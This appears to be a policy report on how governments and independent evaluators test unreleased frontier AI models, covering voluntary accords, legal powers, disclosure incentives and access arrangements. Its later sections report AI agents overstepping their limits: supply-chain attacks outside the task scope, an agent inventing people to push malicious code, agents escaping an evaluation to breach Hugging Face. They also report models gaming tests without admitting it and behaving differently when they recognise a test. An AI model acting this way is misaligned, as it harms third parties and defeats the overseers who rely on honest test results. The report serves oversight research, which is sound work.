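The accord began with no timetable, but the White House agreed dates with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. CNA reported no penalty for missing a date.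 The first real evidence about the accord will come from whether the auditors publish anything and whether a company changes its plans because of their findings.

The US centre has addressed the same problem by issuing voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The guidance sets out ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agent resumes work, and notifying the government. A developer that follows this guidance would tell the government about an escape early, but developers can choose not to follow it.

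### The British agreements

The UK institute's early access depended on pledges that companies made in 2023 and at first kept unevenly. Haven found that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept theirs. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had let the institute test any before release.

By 28 April 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models from leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to a written answer by Narayan, the AI minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but he gave no example and did not say how many of the models were unreleased when the institute tested them. He counted models, while NIST counts evaluations, so the two figures cannot be compared to determine which institute has had more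 access.

When asked whether to require independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that Britain prefers to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". This makes sense for a bank's chatbot, since a financial regulator already supervises the bank. It helps much less when a criminal, whom no regulator supervises, uses AI to break into a hospital's network.

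If a developer refuses access, no law lets the institute compel it. The institute can ask again, ask ministers to apply pressure, or wait until the model is public. Other governments are adopting similar arrangements, including Australia, which has an agreement with Anthropic.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel American developers?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, so the US government might not need a new law to demand access. But Ball and Frazier (2026) go through the relevant parts of the Act in *Kicking the Tires* and argue that it is a poor basis for compulsory testing.

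Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III offers loans, grants and other incentives to produce critical goods. Neither mentions testing a company's product for dangers to the public. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their "books, records and properties". But Ball and Frazier read Title VII as a collection of administrative provisions, usually used to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any of the three titles.

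Supporters of a broader reading can cite the same words in Title VII, since a developer's test results are records and its model is property. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which weakens the objection that AI testing has little to do with defence. Mythos completed the attack in "The Last Ones", the UK institute's simulated company network. A government that expects similar attacks on power stations has a plausible defence reason to inspect such a model.

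In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act could be used this way.

The government's case for compulsion is strongest for documents such as test results, because demanding them closely resembles the industry surveys it already carries out under Title VII. Demanding the model itself, so that officials can attack it for a month with its safeguards off, goes well beyond inspecting property in the ordinary sense. The government could instead try to use Title I to order the developer to sell it early access, but the Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, which may well include an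 unreleased model without safeguards. Even a broad power to gather information would not let the government delay a release. On its most defensible reading, then, the Act would give the government the developer's own account of its model, but none of the independent testing that the institutes exist to do.

The Act might be more useful for cooperation. Title VII allows companies to make some voluntary arrangements that would otherwise break competition law. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

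Ball and Frazier prefer a voluntary test by the US centre two or three weeks before general release. If the centre found a serious cyber threat, it would alert CISA, which could use its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for help to organisations at risk. CISA's director would first have to decide that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. This would be hard to establish, because a test can show that a model can attack hospitals without showing which hospital someone will attack, or when. The plan also relies on publicly disclosed evaluations, whereas the June order created a classified benchmark. The plan would still give defenders a way to act on a bad result if the developer released the model anyway.

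## Why developers agree to be tested, and when they would not

A developer with no legal obligation to hand over an unreleased model will do so only if it expects to gain more than it loses. These expected gains and losses therefore determine which unreleased models an institute can test.

### What a developer gains and pays

Testing by people with classified knowledge is the benefit a developer would find hardest to get elsewhere. Governments classify much of what they know about weapons and hostile hackers, so a company's own staff may not recognise when a model's answer is dangerous. Government specialists can, and they can also tell the developer at least something about what attackers are trying to do. An institute may also have testing expertise that a smaller developer lacks.

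Testing can help a developer's reputation too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the American chemical industry, notes that a company that follows a recognised scheme can argue after an accident that it was not negligent. A developer whose model later helped a criminal could likewise point out that the government had tested it. Developers may also hope that government departments will buy a model their own experts have examined, and that ministers will see less need for a law.

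Developers also have reasons to refuse testing. It takes time, which matters when competitors are about to release models. Sharing an unreleased model creates another place it can leak from. A bad finding may mean months of repairs or a postponed launch, and it may alarm the government. The US centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the export controls against Anthropic, but another developer could still worry about how officials might use a test result.

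A simple inequality puts these together. The developer submits its model if

B > D + p × L

Here B is the total benefit, D is the cost of delay and possible leaks, p is the developer's own estimate of the chance of a bad finding, and L is the loss that a bad finding would cause. As an invented example, suppose B is $30 million, D is $14 million and L is $100 million. A developer that puts the chance of a bad finding at 10% expects to pay 14 + 10 = $24 million, which is less than the $30 million benefit, so it agrees to be tested. A developer that puts the chance at 30% expects to pay 14 + 30 = $44 million, so it refuses. The break-even point is 16%.

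The models most likely to have serious faults are therefore the ones an institute is least likely to see. Suppose ten developers have one model each, and the chance of a serious fault is 10% for five of the models and 30% for the other five. If all ten developers submitted their models, testers would find two serious faults on average. If only the five safer developers did, testers would examine half the models but find, on average, only a quarter of the faults. They would record a fault rate of 10%, when the true rate across all ten models is 20%.

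Better testing can discourage more developers from submitting. If the institute doubles its chance of finding a fault, the safer developers' chance of a bad finding rises from 10% to 20%, their expected cost rises to 34, and they stop submitting as well. An institute that depends on consent therefore has a reason to limit how thoroughly it tests. Confidentiality has the opposite effect on participation. If keeping results private halves the loss from a bad finding to 50, the riskier developers' expected cost falls from 44 to 29, and they submit. This is probably one reason why the agreements keep so much confidential. An institute may have to choose between informing the public and getting access to the riskier models.

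The inequality overstates how much developers know. A developer that has barely examined its model may put the risk at 10% and submit a model full of faults. L should count only the extra loss from the institute finding the fault. If a hacker would find it a month after launch anyway, the developer may be better off hearing about it early.

### Why silence might count against a developer

Refusing to be tested can itself hurt a developer if outsiders notice. Two economists showed in 1981 that the harm from withholding information could be enough to make nearly every seller disclose the quality of its product, even without a law requiring it.

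Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but may say as little as it likes. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller leaves the box unlabelled, they assume it is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without competitors. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers likewise assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

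Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the process with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers assume that the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by revealing too. That lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45, which leads more students to reveal, and so on until only those with the lowest grades have nothing to gain.

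If AI worked like this, an institute would hardly need a legal power to demand access to models. Developers with reasonably safe models would ask to be tested and publish the results, and customers would assume the worst about developers that published nothing.

But disclosure usually costs something. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting theorist, added a cost to the model in 1983. Let the quality of each developer's model, q, be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let c be the cost of disclosing it. A developer that discloses ends up with q − c. If everyone below some threshold stays silent, the public values the silent developers at their average, which is half the threshold. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

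q − c = q/2, so q = 2c.

Every developer with quality below 2c stays silent, where c is the cost of disclosure. If the cost is 0.1, the worst 20% stay silent and the public values them at 0.1. A developer with quality 0.15 is better than the public thinks, but disclosure would leave it with only 0.05, less than the 0.1 it gets by staying silent. If the cost is 0.3, 60% of developers stay silent, and at 0.5 or above nobody discloses.

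The more burdensome testing is, the less we can infer about a particular developer from its silence. A government can reduce the number of silent developers by making tests quicker and keeping AI models more secure. In this theoretical model, halving the burden of testing halves that number.

### Where AI differs from the theory

In the theory, buyers can see who has disclosed and who has not. But much of the testing of unreleased AI models is confidential. A customer who sees no result cannot tell whether the developer refused a test or took one and did not disclose it, and the developer loses little by staying silent if nobody notices.

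There is still an argument for some secrecy. Herresthal compares testing that outsiders can observe with hidden testing, in which the company chooses whether to reveal what it found. When the people deciding whether to keep a product are inclined to keep it and have a higher safety standard than the company, hidden testing can benefit both sides, but only if they disagree enough. If they disagree less, it helps the company and harms the decision makers.

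The information developers do reveal may not tell the public much. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the information. A developer that announces only that the UK institute tested its model tells the public even less, because the institute does not pass or fail models.

Finding a dangerous ability in a model also may not hurt its sales. A finding that a model can break into a company's network will worry a minister, but it also suggests to customers that the model is very good with software. A finding that the model's safeguards are weak is more clearly embarrassing for the developer.

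The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, and their tests can miss things. In 1985 Ronald Dye, another accounting theorist, showed how such ignorance protects companies that do know they have a problem. Suppose quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a quarter of developers do not know how safe their models are and cannot prove that they don't know. Under the general solution, which Smith sets out, developers who know their quality is below one third will stay silent even if disclosure is free. Half of the silent developers are then ignorant, with an average quality of one half, and the other half are hiding results that average one sixth. The public values them all at one third, which is higher than the true quality of any developer hiding results.

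A badly designed law could encourage developers not to test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that a seller will test its product and disclose the results if disclosure is optional, but may not test if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is optional, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests to clear itself. When the law makes sellers reveal whatever they know, buyers assume that a silent seller has nothing to reveal, so it can safely avoid finding out. A law that made AI developers publish their test results would therefore have to require the tests too.

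Heavier damages can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if caught hiding an estimate of its asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of being caught increase. One likely reason is that buyers will pay more for an asset sold without a disclosed estimate if they expect compensation when it disappoints. A fine paid to the government would not reassure buyers in this way.

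### The chemical industry's experiment

Some of the best evidence on voluntary schemes without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In the 1980s, a series of accidents damaged the whole industry's reputation, above all the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Nick Basta recalls in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* the argument that the industry was trying to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

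Responsible Care's six codes listed over 100 management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution by any set amount. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

They tested the programme's effect using the emissions reports that plants file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

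Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method could draw only on the few companies that joined late or left early. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed these reductions, and more confident that it did not speed them up. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

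The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Only the comparison with non-members shows why a trade association would have been wrong to cite the fall as proof that its programme worked.

The inequality predicts that riskier companies stay away when joining could lead to a bad finding. Responsible Care involved no outside test, so joining carried almost no such risk, and the worst polluters had the most to gain from looking respectable. The membership pattern is therefore consistent with the inequality. The worst performers can be drawn to a scheme that asks only for promises but tend to avoid one with a serious test. An AI developer might gladly sign a public pledge and then decline to submit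 its riskiest model.

The programme later became stricter. By 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

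America's nuclear power companies faced such a threat. Their own association inspected their plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act if a company ignored the association. The association twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that credits this arrangement with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, though the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

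### How AI companies kept their White House promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each of the 16 companies on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

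The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had only a few months to comply. Eleven of the companies got no points for protecting their model weights. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

The indicator most relevant to government testing is whether a company shared non-public safety information with a government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through their 2024 agreements with the US centre. Google and Microsoft had also promised in July 2023 to share such information, but the centre did not announce its agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft until almost three years later.

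These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, and it may have good reason to say nothing, since details of its security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without them. Their evidence on this point is weaker than the chemical study's, which compared members with non-members using reports filed by both. Their results do show how little the public could verify more than a year after most of the companies had signed.

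Vague wording makes a promise easier to keep. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks explaining how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

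Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. The scores apply to documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

### Repeated dealings and the threat of a law

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that the inequality treats each test as a single transaction, whereas a developer deals with the same institute repeatedly. With the invented numbers, a developer loses 14 by submitting a model with a 30% chance of a bad finding, but gains 6 by submitting an ordinary model with a 10% chance. If refusing to submit the risky model ended the relationship, the developer would give up those later gains. Three more ordinary models would be worth 18, which is more than the loss of 14, so a developer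 that counts future tests would submit the risky model as well.

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. According to Smith, managers forecast poor results more often than the standard disclosure models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. Similarly, officials may believe a developer the next time something goes wrong if it has been open about earlier faults.

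An institute without legal powers can't easily punish a developer for refusing a test. If it ends the relationship, it also loses access to that developer's later models, and the developer can guess that the institute would welcome it back. An effective threat has to come from someone else, usually a minister who can propose a law.

Suppose a developer believes that refusing a test would raise the chance of a costly new law by ten percentage points, and that the law would cost it 150. Refusing then has an expected cost of 15, slightly more than the 14 it would lose by submitting the risky model. The law would also burden its competitors, but the developer has no reason to count their losses. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often bears the cost when companies fail to regulate themselves. This problem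 should be smaller in AI than in chemicals, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and each has a strong interest in pressing the others to cooperate.

Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made such a threat in August 2026 when he warned that regulation could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

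That is evidence that voluntary access can work, at least while the companies think a law is possible. But the exceptions matter even if they are few, because the models a developer holds back may be the ones it is most worried about. Narayan was also vague about what would count as failure, so a developer could not tell whether one refusal would bring a law closer. A warning like this loses force if ministers repeat it without acting, or if developers decide that a law is coming whatever they do. In the second case, cooperating might still give them a say in what the law requires.

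## What institutes can find with the access they get, and what becomes of the findings

What testers can find depends largely on how much of the model the developer lets them see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and see the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and the chance to train it further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data. More access allows a more rigorous test but also exposes more to theft. The paper, which Google supported, deals with private evaluators, but government testers face the same trade-off.

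### What each kind of access reveals

Testing through the public interface shows what an ordinary customer can get from a model. It adds little risk, because the developer has already accepted that strangers will use the interface.

Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, both the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone who stole the testers' login to such a version would get the same unrestricted help. The testers also have to contain a model that has lost some of its usual restraints.

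Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text, called the chain of thought, can reveal why a model did something. In one UK test, GPT-6 Astra often asked permission before it attacked, and an automatic reply left the decision to the model. It sometimes took this as permission, even after noting in its reasoning that probably no person had written the reply, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its actions alone would not have revealed this suspicion. Sharing the full text is a risk for the developer, because a competitor could use leaked reasoning to train a rival model.

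An institute that fine-tunes a model can see what the model could do after further training, including training by a criminal who stole its weights. A little training can also bring out an ability that the model has but does not show in a test. But fine-tuning creates a second, possibly more dangerous model, which somebody has to guard and eventually delete.

Testers who have the weights can study the model's internal activity while it runs, for example to look for signs that it has detected a test. Hurel and colleagues think this white-box access probably allows the most accurate risk assessments, but it also carries the greatest risk of theft.

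Testers may be able to work on a developer's servers without showing the developer their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect this guarantee to matter most for cyber tests and tests by governments.

Internal documents let outsiders check the developer's reasoning as well as its model. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

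In November, after seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Testing a finished model could not have shown this. Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly because the details could have given others what its co-founder Sam McCandlish called "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

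The UK institute has had more than black-box access to closed models but, as far as is publicly known, not full white-box access. In 2025 OpenAI gave it versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and monitoring models whose reasoning it could read, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

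In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators could follow a model through its training and question the staff who build it, but they could also take company secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

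Anthropic has since come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to its own risk team's, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact such things as customer data and details of the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. No other evaluator had this level of access at that point.

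METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. Faculty, Accenture's AI business and Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, is less independent. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the details:

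- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
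- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

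OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It may do so, but thezvi is right that the current access falls well short of an employee's. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its inspectors away, while Anthropic chose to invite METR and no law requires it to continue. Neither company has named a government institute among its embedded evaluators.

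### How many attempts a test needs

Testers also need time. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a fault may appear only occasionally. If it occurs in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A fault that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Testers who stop at 100 would miss it more than a third of the time. Once the model is on sale, a million similar attempts by customers would produce the fault about 10,000 times.

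The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test can trigger the fault. If the fault appears only when someone writes in Welsh, 300 attempts in English will not find it. Testers therefore need to vary their tests as well as run many of them.

Large samples take a lot of money and time when each attempt is long. On the UK institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 300 runs would cost about $129,000 and take almost a year and a half if done one after another. Testers can do many runs at once, but only if they have enough computers and the developer allows that much use.

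In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a plan to save time by testing in stages. It would start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Worrying results would lead to more manual work, and the most serious cases would get several weeks of expert testing, perhaps including a study of whether the model helps people carry out harmful tasks. A developer that hands over its model a week before launch therefore leaves no time for the most thorough tests.

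### What the UK institute has found

Many of the UK institute's most striking results come from cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second. In May a newer version of Mythos completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to TechJack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, and became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

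| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, chance alone could produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. On the institute's expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, which suggests they were close. GPT-5.4 was well behind at 52.4%.

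The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better protected network with no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on Zero Energy is probably above 78%.

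Breaking into a real company could be harder than breaking into the test network. The models had their safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But the institute believes the models can probably do more than they did in the test.

In September the institute reported on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits of its task. It tested the model before release, in a simulation, with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model went outside the scope of the task and completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out these attacks even after the testers had rewritten the instructions to make the limits clearer.

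This difference could easily have gone unnoticed in a small sample. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the behaviour in 6.3% of runs, so someone who ran it ten times would have had about an even chance of never seeing it.

The institute also measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

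### The institute's own incident

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK institute, AISI, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that staff had given seven models a hacking challenge, in 122 runs, with live internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

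In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

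Going by the figures, agents misbehaved in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't give reliable failure rates, because agents that reused earlier accounts were not acting independently. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

The institute accepts part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. OpenAI notes that the prompt named several systems as out of scope, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. Some agents, however, misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

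The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has since decided to allow internet access only where it can justify doing so and to introduce monitoring that can block an agent during a test. On 1 October AISI published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

The incident revealed behaviour the institute had not anticipated, but it harmed people who had never agreed to take part in a test. It also gives developers a better reason to hesitate before handing over a version without safeguards.

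### What the tests can miss

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The institute named this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results. The model might attack more freely because nobody will get hurt, or behave better because it is being watched, so the 29.2% figure could be too high or too low. It is also unclear whether the agents in the July incident recognised that they were dealing with real people.

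A test that finds no failures has the same problem. On 3 September, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and risks. Six days later, the company added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. A high score can therefore overstate a model's ability unless somebody checks how the model got it.

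Results can also go out of date. The institute's 2024 plan called for new tests after major changes such as new tools, further training or the ability to handle longer inputs. A better scaffold developed by others can also make an old model more capable, even if the model's developer changes nothing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

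Tests of a finished model also don't directly show what happens during training or inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

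An institute that tested one copy of the model shortly before release could easily have missed this, because it involved many agents working together on the developer's own computers. Access to records of training and internal tests might have helped, but they are also hard to examine. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

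California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, as ITPro reported. Even if a court rejects that number, the case shows how much outsiders depend on companies to disclose such incidents.

Once an incident is public, an institute can look for the same behaviour in other models. After testing GPT-6 Astra, the UK institute said that information from earlier incidents was valuable, but that finding new kinds of failure was an urgent and unsolved problem.

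### From finding to fix

Testers normally report faults to the developer privately. One of the best documented examples involves the US centre and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff studied the product before release and later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker.

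They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking and built an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, TMCnet reported.

This is good evidence that voluntary testing can lead to a fix, because OpenAI described the fault, credited the people who found it and said how long the repair took. But the account is OpenAI's own, and if the centre found the flaws in the released version, customers were already using a vulnerable product.

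OpenAI gave less detail about the UK institute's work on safeguards against biological misuse. The institute sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and in response OpenAI made engineering changes, retrained models and updated how it enforced its policies. They also met weekly. Regular contact makes it easier to retest after a fix, and retesting matters because a developer may block the exact prompts in a report without removing the underlying weakness.

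Broader claims of influence are harder to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but that number does not show how many the developers fixed or would have found anyway. The institute's reports may have contributed to the 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, but developers also have their own security staff and their own reasons to improve.

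### Advice and publication

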